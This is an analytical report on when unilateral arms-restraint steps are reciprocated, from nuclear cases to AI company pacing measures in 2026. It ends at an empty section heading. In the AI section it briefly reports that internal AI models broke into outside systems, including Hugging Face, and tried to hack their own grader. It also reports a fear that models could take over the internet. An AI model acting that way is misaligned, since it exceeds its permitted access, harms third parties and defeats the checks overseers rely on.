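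The United States did not accept the offer before New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In March, Stefanovich thought both sides were still observing the limits to some extent.

The talks came to nothing. In July the Russian ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused Washington of ignoring the offer. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for a Russian state news site, quotes him as conceding that the United States was not yet talking about adding warheads. But he said it had confirmed that it was ready to return stored warheads to missiles that carry fewer than they can hold, and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. When the six months ended in August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом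 хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the paper that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

Russian officials have continued to complain. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Russia and its military allies regretted that nobody had taken up Russia's offer to preserve the treaty's limits, according to the state outlet Sputnik (2026, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START Not Implemented*).

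On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration contains no limits on arsenals. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

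The Chinese build-up is now a large part of the problem, because American officials are reluctant to accept limits that bind only two of the three powers. Before the summit, Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own in return. He called that "a hard thing". In a small change on the Chinese side, Xi's statement for the summit left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will join arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

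Putin's offer has received no formal answer, though the two countries seem to have matched each other's restraint for at least the first weeks after the treaty expired. What has happened since is less clear. Missile silos and submarines can be counted by satellite, but only inspectors can check how many warheads a missile carries, and neither country now admits them. The year of restraint that Putin offered ends in February 2027.

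## Research on when unilateral steps are answered, 1987–2026

Historians can explain each of these initiatives in several ways, and one case rarely settles which explanation is right. Political scientists have therefore looked for patterns across many exchanges. Some have counted governments' actions toward one another, month by month, over decades. Others have worked out what a sensible government should conclude from a rival's concession, or compared a few cases to see what the successful ones had in common.

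### An arms race in equations

The statistical work grew out of a model that Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pacifist, proposed in 1939. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, credit it as the first formal support for the idea that states in an arms race copy each other. In a simple version, the yearly change in a country's arms depends on its rival's arms, its own arms and a fixed amount of hostility or goodwill:

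change in North's arms = *k* × South's arms − *a* × North's arms + *g*

Here *k* measures how strongly North reacts to South, *a* how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* its underlying attitude. Suppose that for both countries *k* is 0.2, *a* is 0.1 and *g* is −10, so that each would disarm if it did not feel threatened. If both have 110 units of arms, each adds one unit in the first year and more in every later year. The race reverses only if their combined total falls below 200. If North cuts its arms to 95, the total is 205 and the race resumes. If North cuts to 80, the total is 190. South then cuts 5 units in the first year while North regains 4, and both arsenals eventually shrink.

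A large cut can therefore succeed where a small one fails. But if *a* is larger than *k*, no single cut has a lasting effect, because both countries drift back to their old levels. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, research on real states has found little support for models of this kind. They also describe a puzzle that Dina Zinnes raised in 1980: copying the other side works very well in games and experiments, but the evidence that governments do it is mixed.

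### Counting what governments do

Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) examined relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989 for such copying. It used "event data", which researchers produce by recording who did what to whom in news reports and scoring each act for friendliness or hostility. The Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB), one large collection, drew on more than 70 sources and used a 15-point scale. To get a monthly score, researchers subtract the points for one country's hostile acts towards another from the points for its friendly acts. With invented weights, a month with one trade agreement (14 points) and two angry speeches (6 points each) would score 2.

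Goldstein and Freeman analysed these scores with vector autoregression, a method that economists use for quantities that influence one another. It predicts how each country treats each of the others from the recent conduct of all three. With only two countries and one month of memory, the Soviet equation would be:

Soviet score this month = constant + *b* × Soviet score last month + *c* × American score last month

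The number *b* measures inertia, a government's tendency to keep doing what it has been doing, and *c* measures reciprocity. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.3 for both countries, and the United States makes one friendly gesture worth 10 points. The Soviet score rises by 3 points the next month and stays there for another month, then the gain shrinks to about a third of a point after a year. If the United States instead adds a new 10-point gesture every month, the Soviet score climbs to nearly 19 points above where it began.

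Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, called the conduct of the three powers "a relatively stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity". Earlier studies had mostly left out China. Goldstein and Freeman found that events between two of the powers could affect the other two relationships, though not equally. They described the improvement in relations over the decades as "two steps forward, one step back". This fits Osgood's view that a government should expect little from one gesture and persist through setbacks.

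They also used their equations to simulate different strategies. *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, by Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, reports that the most effective was a version of GRIT with steadily growing cooperation. A version that simply continued its concessions improved relations only while they lasted. This is weaker support for GRIT than it seems, because the equations already included a tendency for friendly acts to bring friendly replies, so a strategy with more friendly acts was bound to do well. Goldstein and Freeman had also estimated the size of the replies from years when hardly anyone was following such a strategy. A government facing repeated concessions from its rival might respond more warmly than before, or might wait for the next one.

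Goldstein and Freeman also studied six real initiatives: two by the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai in the 1950s, President Johnson's 1966 goodwill gestures, Nixon's 1972 visit to China, and Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear tests and 1986 speech at Vladivostok. Schneider and colleagues thought this part of the book somewhat impressionistic, because Goldstein and Freeman did not test statistically whether the initiatives had caused what followed.

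### A test of Gorbachev's initiatives

Schneider and colleagues extended COPDAB to the end of 1989, which gave them 504 months of data on Soviet conduct towards the United States. They then used a statistical test to compare three explanations for why that conduct improved: Gorbachev's rise to power, his unilateral initiatives, and American pressure under Reagan.

After allowing for inertia and for American conduct in the same month, one study found that the Soviet score rose by about 35 points when Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and stayed higher. A starting date of December 1984, when he was already chairing Politburo meetings while his predecessor was ill, fitted almost as well. The months in which he announced initiatives showed no additional effect.

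The test measured Soviet conduct, not the American response to it, so the result is weaker evidence against GRIT than it first appears. It shows that the Soviet Union was not unusually friendly overall in the months of the initiatives. Schneider and colleagues suggest this was partly because Soviet officials accused Washington of inflexibility when it refused an offer such as the test halt, and those accusations counted as hostile acts. They add that the COPDAB scale gives little weight to tacit bargaining. The initiatives also came from the same leader whose arrival explained the general improvement, so the statistics could not easily separate the two.

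The study gave little support to the case for pressure. American conduct did not become significantly more hostile when Reagan took office, because relations had already worsened in the second half of Jimmy Carter's term. Soviet conduct followed American conduct more closely under Reagan than in the 1970s, but Schneider and colleagues could not tell whether American firmness had made the Soviet Union more cooperative.

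The strength of reciprocity also varied a great deal during the Cold War, which an average for the whole period would hide. When the American score changed by one point, the Soviet score in the same month typically changed by 0.56 points under Truman, 0.46 under Reagan and only 0.03 under Johnson, during the Vietnam War.

### Secrets and common causes

Event data can include only what people reported. A coder would have scored the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 as cooperation, since nobody outside a small Soviet circle knew about the country's biological weapons programme. These methods are therefore least reliable for detecting what critics of unilateral restraint fear most, that the rival is secretly exploiting it.

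Researchers can also mistake a joint arrangement for a reply. When the two superpowers agreed on the hotline in June 1963, each received a friendly score for that month, although neither was responding to a concession by the other. A shared shock, such as a war between two smaller countries, can lead both superpowers to issue threats. Their scores then fall together, and researchers may mistake this for retaliation. Goldstein and Freeman allowed for one outside influence by adding China to their analysis, but many others remained.

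The scoring is another weakness, because somebody has to decide how many hostile speeches equal one troop withdrawal. The political scientist Gary King objected that the usual statistical methods suit quantities that change smoothly, whereas political acts happen one at a time. Schneider and colleagues replied that monthly totals can represent something continuous, the diplomatic climate, as long as there are enough events. This defence is reasonable for the superpowers, whose many dealings were reported in the newspapers, but not for rivals that seldom deal with each other.

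In the 1990s researchers began using computers to read and code the news, which let them study shorter periods and more countries. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, compiled weekly scores for the war in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995. They found reciprocity, but also an opposite pattern they called bullying, in which one side answers hostility with concessions and cooperation with hostility. A unilateral concession to such a rival makes matters worse.

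In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) examined 12 pairs of states or parties. Reciprocity was widespread, and nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict showed it, but it did not predict whether a pair would become friendlier over the long run. They concluded that regional states needed reciprocity, or responsiveness to American actions, to increase their cooperation, but that neither was enough. Two enemies can also repay each other's hostility for decades, so a government that knows its rival reciprocates has learned only that a friendly move might bring a friendly reply.

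Governments also ignore some of what their rivals do. Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, estimated how much hostility the United States and the Soviet Union would tolerate from other countries before they were likely to retaliate. Lebovic measured only responses to hostility, but if governments have a similar threshold for friendly acts, they may ignore a very small concession.

In *Detecting reciprocity at global scale*, Frank, Obradovich and colleagues (2018) used a different method to look for evidence of cause and effect. They tested whether one country's conduct could be reconstructed from another's record, which should be possible if the first country influences the second. They found influence in both directions between many pairs of countries, and in only one direction between others. In a one-way pair, restraint by the country that adjusts to its rival may not change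 the rival's conduct.

### What a costly answer reveals

These statistical models treat a concession as a stimulus, while in signalling theory its effect depends on what a rival can learn from it. Yoder and Haynes trace the logic to a 1997 article by the political scientist James Fearon, who described two ways to make a signal costly. A government can sink a cost by accepting an immediate loss that it bears whatever happens next, as Gorbachev did when he disbanded tank divisions. Or it can tie its own hands, so that it suffers a loss only if it breaks its word. A president who makes a public promise ties his hands to the extent that voters would punish him for going back on it.

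A concession is informative only if it hurts an exploiter more than a trustworthy government. Yoder and Haynes give the example of a state that spends its money on weapons useful mainly for defence. An aggressor that did this would lose its chance to attack, while a state that never meant to attack would lose very little. A rival would learn much less from a concession that hurts both equally, such as closing hospitals to save money for foreign aid.

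The same reasoning applies to the rival's answer. Suppose North's trust in South, meaning the probability that South is trustworthy, starts at 0.4. North takes a step and invites South to make a demanding concession in return. A trustworthy South would do so with probability 0.9 and an exploiter with probability 0.3. If South answers, North's trust becomes:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36/0.54 = 2/3

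This is just enough for North to risk full restraint with the payoffs in the earlier example. But if South can answer by giving up so little that even an exploiter would do it with probability 0.8, an answer raises North's trust only to 0.36/0.84, or about 0.43.

| Kind of answer invited | Chance that South answers | North's trust after an answer | North's trust after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 54% | 0.67 | 0.09 |
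| Cheap | 84% | 0.43 | 0.25 |

North is more likely to get an answer that demands little of its rival, but learns much less from it. North also learns more from silence when an answer would have demanded a lot, although it may be misjudging a trustworthy rival whose generals or voters prevented a response.

This is a problem for GRIT because Osgood wanted the first steps to carry little risk, and a step that is safe for the side taking it is usually also safe for an exploiter to copy. A step that would distinguish the two types is riskier, and in the example it has a 46 per cent chance of going unanswered. Few steps may be both safe and convincing.

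A long series of steps helps if the answers are independent of one another. Ten easy answers in a row would then raise North's trust from 0.4 to just above two-thirds, as much as one demanding answer. But an exploiter waiting for a larger concession would answer every easy step, so ten answers would give North no more evidence than one.

Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance shows how large a first step should be. Two sides meet twice, and the first meeting is worth *s* times as much as the second. In the version that Yoder and Haynes use, a trustworthy side gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from racing while the other holds back, while an exploiter gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from racing while the other holds back. Either type gets 0 if both sides race and −1 if it holds back while the other races. Each side believes with probability *p* that the other is trustworthy. If trustworthy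 sides hold back at the first meeting and exploiters race, each side then knows which type it is facing.

An exploiter that races at once can expect to gain 2*sp* at the first meeting and nothing at the second, because its rival will then race too. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it can expect *s*(2*p* − 1) at the first meeting and 2*p* at the second, when it cheats. The exploiter gains nothing by pretending if *s* is at least 2*p*.

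A trustworthy side can expect *s*(3*p* − 1) and then 2*p* if it holds back, or *sp* and then nothing if it races. So when *p* is below one half, it will hold back if *s* is at most 2*p*/(1 − 2*p*).

Between these two limits, an exploiter would lose too much by faking a concession, but the risk of making one is still acceptable to a trustworthy side. When trust is 0.4, the first meeting can be worth 0.8–4 times as much as the second. This range narrows to 0.4–0.67 when trust is 0.2 and to 0.2–0.25 when trust is 0.1. Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find a suitable step, however suspicious they are at first. His result supports Osgood's advice to begin with smaller steps when distrust is deep. But governments have to judge the size of the step more precisely as distrust deepens, and they don't know a rival's level of trust to within a tenth.

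Offensive realists doubt that states can strike this balance. They argue that a frightened state will find any convincing signal too dangerous to send, and that when exploitation is difficult, aggressors will send the same signals as everyone else. The experiment by Yoder and Haynes gives them some support. When trustworthy players should rationally have cooperated at the first meeting, 43 per cent did not. Those who did not cooperate raised their trust by less after seeing a partner cooperate than those who did. They also identified their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time compared with 79 per cent.

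Some players, then, were consistently too suspicious, and governments may be too. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, points out that policymakers have to pick out a rival's signal from an overwhelming amount of often conflicting information. They also know that states have reasons to manipulate what others see. A step can involve enough sacrifice to be credible in theory and still fail because the officials who receive it expect a trick.

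### Austria in 1955

The Soviet withdrawal from Austria is an early example of a convincing concession. Larson (1987), in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty*, observed that scholars had written much about how the superpowers managed crises and very little about how they avoided them. The two sides cooperated over Austria, although many people during the Cold War thought even tacit cooperation between them was impossible.

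American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied Austria since 1945. In April 1953, a few weeks after Stalin's death, President Eisenhower said that signing an Austrian treaty was one of the ways the Soviet Union could show sincere intent. The Soviet government had insisted on linking Austria to a settlement for Germany, but it dropped this condition early in 1955. That April, it agreed with Austrian leaders in Moscow that Soviet troops would leave and Austria would be neutral. *Hidden Hands and Cross-Purposes* (2012) calls this bargain a "political quid pro quo".

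The foreign ministers of the four powers signed the treaty in Vienna on 15 May, and all the occupying troops left that autumn. Ferring notes in *The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 and the Cold War* that, for Austrians, the treaty ended 17 years of foreign occupation, counting from the German invasion of 1938. In July the leaders of the four powers met in Geneva for the first East-West summit since the war.

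Only part of this was unilateral. The Soviet Union gave up its condition about Germany without a matching Western concession, but it withdrew its troops under a deal in which the Western powers left too. The withdrawal was still a strong signal, because Soviet troops could return only by invading a neutral country. Eisenhower had also said in advance what would count as evidence, so his government could not easily dismiss the signed treaty as a trick.

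The Soviet Union also had competitive reasons to withdraw from Austria. West Germany had joined NATO only days before the signing. Mueller, in *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?*, used newly declassified Soviet documents to show that Moscow wanted Austria to demonstrate what other Western countries might gain from neutrality. A government can therefore make a real concession while hoping to weaken its rival's alliance. The thaw did not last long, because Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising the following year.

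Charles Kupchan, a political scientist at Georgetown University, studied slower and more complete reconciliations in his 2010 book *How Enemies Become Friends*. He found that they typically begin when a state faces more threats than it can handle and makes a concession to one rival so it can deal with the others. Britain did this in 1896, when it accepted an American demand for arbitration over Venezuela's border with British Guiana. If the rival responds with restraint and both sides continue, contacts between the two societies grow and people gradually stop thinking of the other country as an enemy.

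Kupchan argued that a lasting peace of this kind also depends on compatible social orders, some common culture and governments that accept limits on their own power. Britain and the United States met these conditions more fully than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did. A unilateral concession may start the process between very different states, but on Kupchan's account the process is less likely to end in friendship.

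### The conditions for an answer

Bidgood and Revill compared the American renunciation of biological weapons, Gorbachev's test halt and the nuclear cuts of 1991. Their comparison suggests that a rival is more likely to accept an initiative as genuine and respond to it under these conditions:

- Both sides are at similar stages of modernising their weapons, preferably near the end, so that neither has to give up a programme it has just begun.
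- The step is costly and difficult to reverse.
- The government taking the step tells its rival privately before announcing it.
- The two sides already have some trust in each other, or at least know each other's leaders.
- Leaders on both sides have enough support at home, or enough control over their officials, to act.

They also advise governments to build on a recent success, state exactly what an initiative covers, and show publicly that they have carried it out even if the rival does not respond or believe them.

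Two of these conditions fit poorly with GRIT. Osgood wanted early steps that a government could undo if they went wrong, whereas Bidgood and Revill, in line with signalling theory, recommend steps that are hard to undo. Osgood also meant his strategy for rivals that did not trust each other, but Bidgood and Revill conclude from 1991 that "a fair amount of trust and mutual respect must already exist" for a rival to interpret an initiative correctly. If so, unilateral steps are better at deepening trust than at creating it.

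The table applies the conditions to their three cases and to four others.

| Initiative | State of the weapons programmes | Cost and reversibility | Trust and private notice | Room at home | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet concession on Austria, 1955 | Not at issue | Hard to reverse | Little trust; talks with Austria first | New Soviet leaders willing to change policy | Western powers signed and withdrew |
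| Kennedy's test pledge, 1963 | Both had just finished many tests | Cheap; easy to reverse | Little trust; informal notice | Kennedy faced strong critics | Soviet pause, then a treaty |
| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Americans saw little use for the weapons; Soviet programme about to grow | Cheap; hard to reverse | Little trust; no notice | Wide in Washington | A treaty and secret cheating |
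| Gorbachev's test halt, 1985 | American build-up under way; Soviet one slowing | Some cost; easy to reverse | Little trust; a day's notice | Wide in Moscow, narrow in Washington | No matching halt; later talks on monitoring |
| Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988 | American build-up levelling off | Costly; slow to reverse | Growing trust | Wide in Moscow; NATO voters wanted a response | Western proposal within six months |
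| Bush's nuclear cuts, 1991 | Both had largely finished modernising | Cheap; partly irreversible | High trust; briefing and call that day | Wide in Washington; some doubters in Moscow | Soviet cuts within eight days |
| Russia's missile moratorium, 2019 | Russia accused of having deployed already; United States starting | Easy to reverse | Very little trust; letters to leaders came later | Little interest in Washington | No matching promise |

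Bush met most of the conditions in 1991, while Gorbachev in 1985 and Putin in 2019 met few. But no single condition separates all the successes from all the failures. Kennedy got a response despite very little trust, with a reversible pledge that required little sacrifice. Nixon took a step that was hard to reverse, and the Soviet Union cheated. The troop cuts of 1988 were the largest military sacrifice, yet the West took far longer to respond to them than Gorbachev took to respond to Bush.

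Answered and unanswered steps differ most clearly in whether the rival could respond without giving up something it still wanted. Khrushchev was already interested in a test ban in 1963, and Gorbachev had proposed several of the measures Bush announced. In 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union stopped. In 1972 Soviet leaders could sign a treaty that provided for no inspectors and keep their weapons.

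Schneider and colleagues describe simulations by George Downs and David Rocke that had similar results. Large cooperative gestures worked best when the opponent was unlikely to prefer an arms race over mutual restraint, when each side could read the other's moves clearly, and when leaders gave weight to the long term. But these conditions are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Historians infer what a government wanted partly from what it did, so they risk explaining its response by a preference they know about mainly from that response.

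### The limits of comparing cases

Leaders are more likely to take unilateral steps when they expect a good response, so these steps look more effective than they would be if governments took them in every arms race. Suppose that a unilateral step would succeed in 30 of 100 arms races. If leaders judge their chances correctly 80 per cent of the time and act only when they expect success, they will act in 24 of the 30 races where a step would succeed and in 14 of the 70 where it would fail. Their success rate will be 63 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if they acted in all 100.

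Researchers add to the problem by choosing famous cases. Minor gestures that a rival ignored rarely get a book or a place in an archive collection. There is also some bias in the opposite direction, because a government may turn to unilateral steps only after negotiations have failed, when its rival is unusually stubborn. Nobody has a complete list of initiatives, so it is unclear which bias is larger.

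The research also has too few cases to test so many conditions. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that having only three examples, all American or Soviet, limits how far their findings apply elsewhere. The conditions also tend to occur together. By 1991 the Cold War was ending, which had raised trust, reduced the need for new weapons and made cuts popular, so researchers cannot tell from this case which of these mattered most.

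Event data have this problem too. They cover hundreds of months, but those months contain only a few important initiatives by a few leaders. Neither method can show what the rival would have done without the initiative. The Soviet government was short of money in 1991 and might have cut its tactical nuclear weapons even without Bush's announcement, though perhaps more slowly.

Bidgood and Revill think nuclear initiatives are unlikely to succeed at present because the nuclear powers are renewing their arsenals and in some cases expanding them. They expect better opportunities when money and political support for these programmes level off, and see some already in space and in biological weapons. However, an arms race does most of its damage while the new weapons are still on the way. If they are right, a government that waits for better conditions will more often have its restraint reciprocated,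 but by then both sides will have built much of what an earlier agreement could have prevented.

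## Unilateral restraint in AI and how rivals have responded, 2022–2026

The United States and China are both still expanding their AI industries, and neither government has halted work on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time and the development of their successors). Companies have taken most of the steps towards restraint. Nearly all of these companies are American, and they took nearly all of these steps in 2026. Many people have also urged others to slow down, but these appeals are not restraint, because they don't commit the speaker to anything.

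### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments first pledged restraint over AI's role in nuclear weapons, not over the pace of AI development. In June 2022 the British defence ministry promised that people would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. That summer Britain, France and the United States told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans involved in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review in October. None of the three governments made its pledge conditional on what Russia or China did.

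In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make similar statements. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Biden-Xi statement was partly an answer to the 2022 pledges. China accepted a commitment that the three Western governments had made without it, and did so only four months after suspending nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. But this took more than two years, and the two leaders made the statement together, so it was closer to an informal parallel understanding than to a unilateral Chinese step. It was also narrower than the 2022 pledges, because it mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons and left out actions that inform that decision, which would include software that tells a president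 whether missiles are on the way.

Neither side gave up much by making this pledge, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Outsiders also cannot inspect a rival's command system to see who or what is in charge, so a government that planned to exploit its rival's restraint could make the pledge as easily as a trustworthy one. China's agreement is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a more demanding step.

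### Company promises and appeals before June 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the best-known early appeal to AI companies. Its open letter asked all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading laboratory did so. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

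Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went further that September by promising to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within a year, which is some evidence that competitors will copy one company's rules. Competition also weakened these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Firstpost reported that Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

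Anthropic also restricted what customers could do with its models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a sceptical Chinese analysis, describes how the company refused to drop limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons from a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks. Those companies gained business, while Anthropic said it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. It is less clear whether they accepted uses that Anthropic had refused.

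In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and gave access to about 40 organisations instead. On 4 June it called on the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause together, warning that within two years AI systems might design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement). It said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less, and that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with some way to check that they had.

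Five days later Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Fudan analysts saw this as evidence that leading companies would not slow down voluntarily. They also pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days before its appeal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "fear-based marketing". Because Anthropic was still launching products while asking everyone to stop, its Chinese and American rivals had little reason to believe the appeal.

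### American limits on American models

By then the American government had begun to restrict its own companies. An executive order of 2 June called for a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI agreed to a limited release of its new model, GPT-5.6.

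The framework exempted Chinese models that anyone can download and run. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, points out in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the United States was therefore restricting American models much more than Chinese ones.

The administration kept the framework secret, though it could have presented these limits to China as the first step in an exchange. The limits covered the release of models but not their training, so American companies could keep improving their systems in private. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful downloadable model. It would be unfair to call this release exploitation of American restraint, because Washington had not offered China any restraint to match.

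### The July incidents and the employees' letter

In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models they used internally had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In the more serious case, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

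Both halts were real, but each company was dealing with its own accident, and neither turned its halt into a formal pause that others could join. The similar timing is therefore not evidence that one company was responding to the other. Researchers face the same problem with event data, where a common cause can look like reciprocity.

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they favoured coordination. Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down as soon as possible, and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow future development as needed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Both companies endorsed the letter, but it did not define pacing, and endorsing it did not oblige them to do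 anything.

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was due to lead the American delegation to AI talks with China later that month. The Center for American Progress noted that his argument assumed China would not cooperate, so Chinese cooperation might in principle change his mind. But it might make no difference, just as the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union stopped.

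### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that combined an appeal with a commitment (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of models might be able to take over the entire internet.

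He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

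Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. This fits the definition of a unilateral initiative, though it limited the company's secrecy more than its speed. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. The commitment could still make later restraint more believable, because evaluators inside the company could see whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

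Acting alone also avoids a problem with competition law, which generally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products but does not stop one company from slowing down by itself. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support to be lawful.

According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay, and the head of Google DeepMind agreed that AI was moving too fast. None of them stopped. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) reported that the White House science adviser had told companies they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would lose the United States its competitive edge over China. Karpf accepted that competition made AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry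 regulate itself, particularly when the company proposing the plan was already winning the race.

The closest thing to a response came on 29 September, when President Donald Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that they promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his outside evaluators. However, the accord was not legally binding and did not ask anyone to slow down.

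### The measures of 30 November

Anthropic's first announced slowdown came at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law to control the pace of frontier AI and described the first steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Amodei still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but said the industry needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

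Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that the company had acted "proactively". Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

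The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and might lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes the measure as experimental. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

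Suppose a company needs 12 weeks to get from one model to the next. A two-week wait of this kind would stretch the cycle to 14 weeks at most, slowing the company by about 14 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because its staff and older models would keep working during the wait. If AI later shortened the cycle to four weeks, the same wait could stretch it to six and slow the company by a third. However fast its models became, the company could not use more than 26 new generations in a year. The rule therefore has little effect now but would matter more if self-improvement greatly sped up AI development.

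Reports differed on what else Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while most others described the delay to pre-training. The difference matters because a company can hold back a product while continuing to train its successor, as the American limits in June allowed.

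It is unclear how much the measures hurt Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have found the delay reassuring, or too short to do harm. Either way, the rise makes the delay less convincing as a sacrifice. A rival might also conclude that a company near the front of the race could easily spare six weeks.

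Altman published an essay on the same day, saying that OpenAI had also slowed its internal development, "at a real competitive cost". Because of the timing, the essay cannot have been a reply to Anthropic's announcement, although the two companies might have known of each other's plans. OpenAI's earlier slowdown could not serve as an invitation to reciprocate while rivals did not know about it. No other laboratory is known to have adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait.

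Anthropic followed some of Osgood's rules by announcing a small, specific and reversible step and carrying it out without a promise from anyone else. But it did not offer to go further if a rival responded. It tied the length of the training delay to its own progress on safety, and Amodei asked Congress rather than competitors to take the next step. If Anthropic resumes training in January, its rivals will not know whether their failure to respond was part of the reason.

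### How China responded

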